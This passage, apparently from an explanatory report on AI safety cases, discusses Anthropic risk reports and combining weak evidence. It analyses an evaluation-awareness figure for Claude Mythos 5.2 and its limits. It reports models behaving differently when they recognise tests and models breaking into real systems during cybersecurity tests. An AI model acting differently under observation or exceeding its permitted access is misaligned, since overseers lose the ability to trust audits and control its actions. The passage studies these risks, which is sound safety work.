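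Developers have also published arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In another Anthropic risk report, "exploratory" interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence that the model couldn't have undermined its own alignment assessment. The others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and the results of tests of its ability to commit sabotage. Interpretability thus supports confidence in the behavioral tests but doesn't replace them.

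Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument as eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and the alignment assessment. Two of these support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

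Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't fail together. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 20% of the time if their failures have the same cause. Models' ability to recognize tests could be such a cause, since it might mislead the assessment of every recent model in the same way. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that this ability may be more common than the company believes.

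After disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

### Analyzing a published claim

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a figure that comes directly from interpretability. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behavior, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that readings from inside the model connect its awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

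| Part of the index | The claim about Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Target property | In 43% of transcripts, the judge gives evaluation awareness a score of at least 6 |
| Input domain | Transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit |
| Permitted interventions | None required by the scale, which refers only to readings of internal states |
| Tolerated error | A cutoff of 6 out of 10, with no allowance for the judge's mistakes |

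A high score is defined to mean that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". That is a causal claim, but readings alone can satisfy the scale, and they are evidence of association. Perhaps the model recognized the test but would have made the same choice anyway. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the awareness, rerun the same audits and compare the choices, using other changes of the same size as controls. Anthropic ran an earlier experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

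cheema makes a related objection, that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, in size or even in direction. Without one, a reviewer can't convert the 43% into a corrected rate of bad behavior. An increase from 36% to 43% also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is less safe than Opus 5.5. It may only mean that audit results say less about how the newer model behaves elsewhere.

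A cautious reviewer could still use the figure by setting aside every transcript with a high score. In an audit of 3,000 independent transcripts that found no harmful behavior, this would leave 1,710 and raise the upper limit on the rate of harm from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The new limit would cover only situations like those in the remaining transcripts, and the judge may have missed some cases in which the model knew it was being tested.
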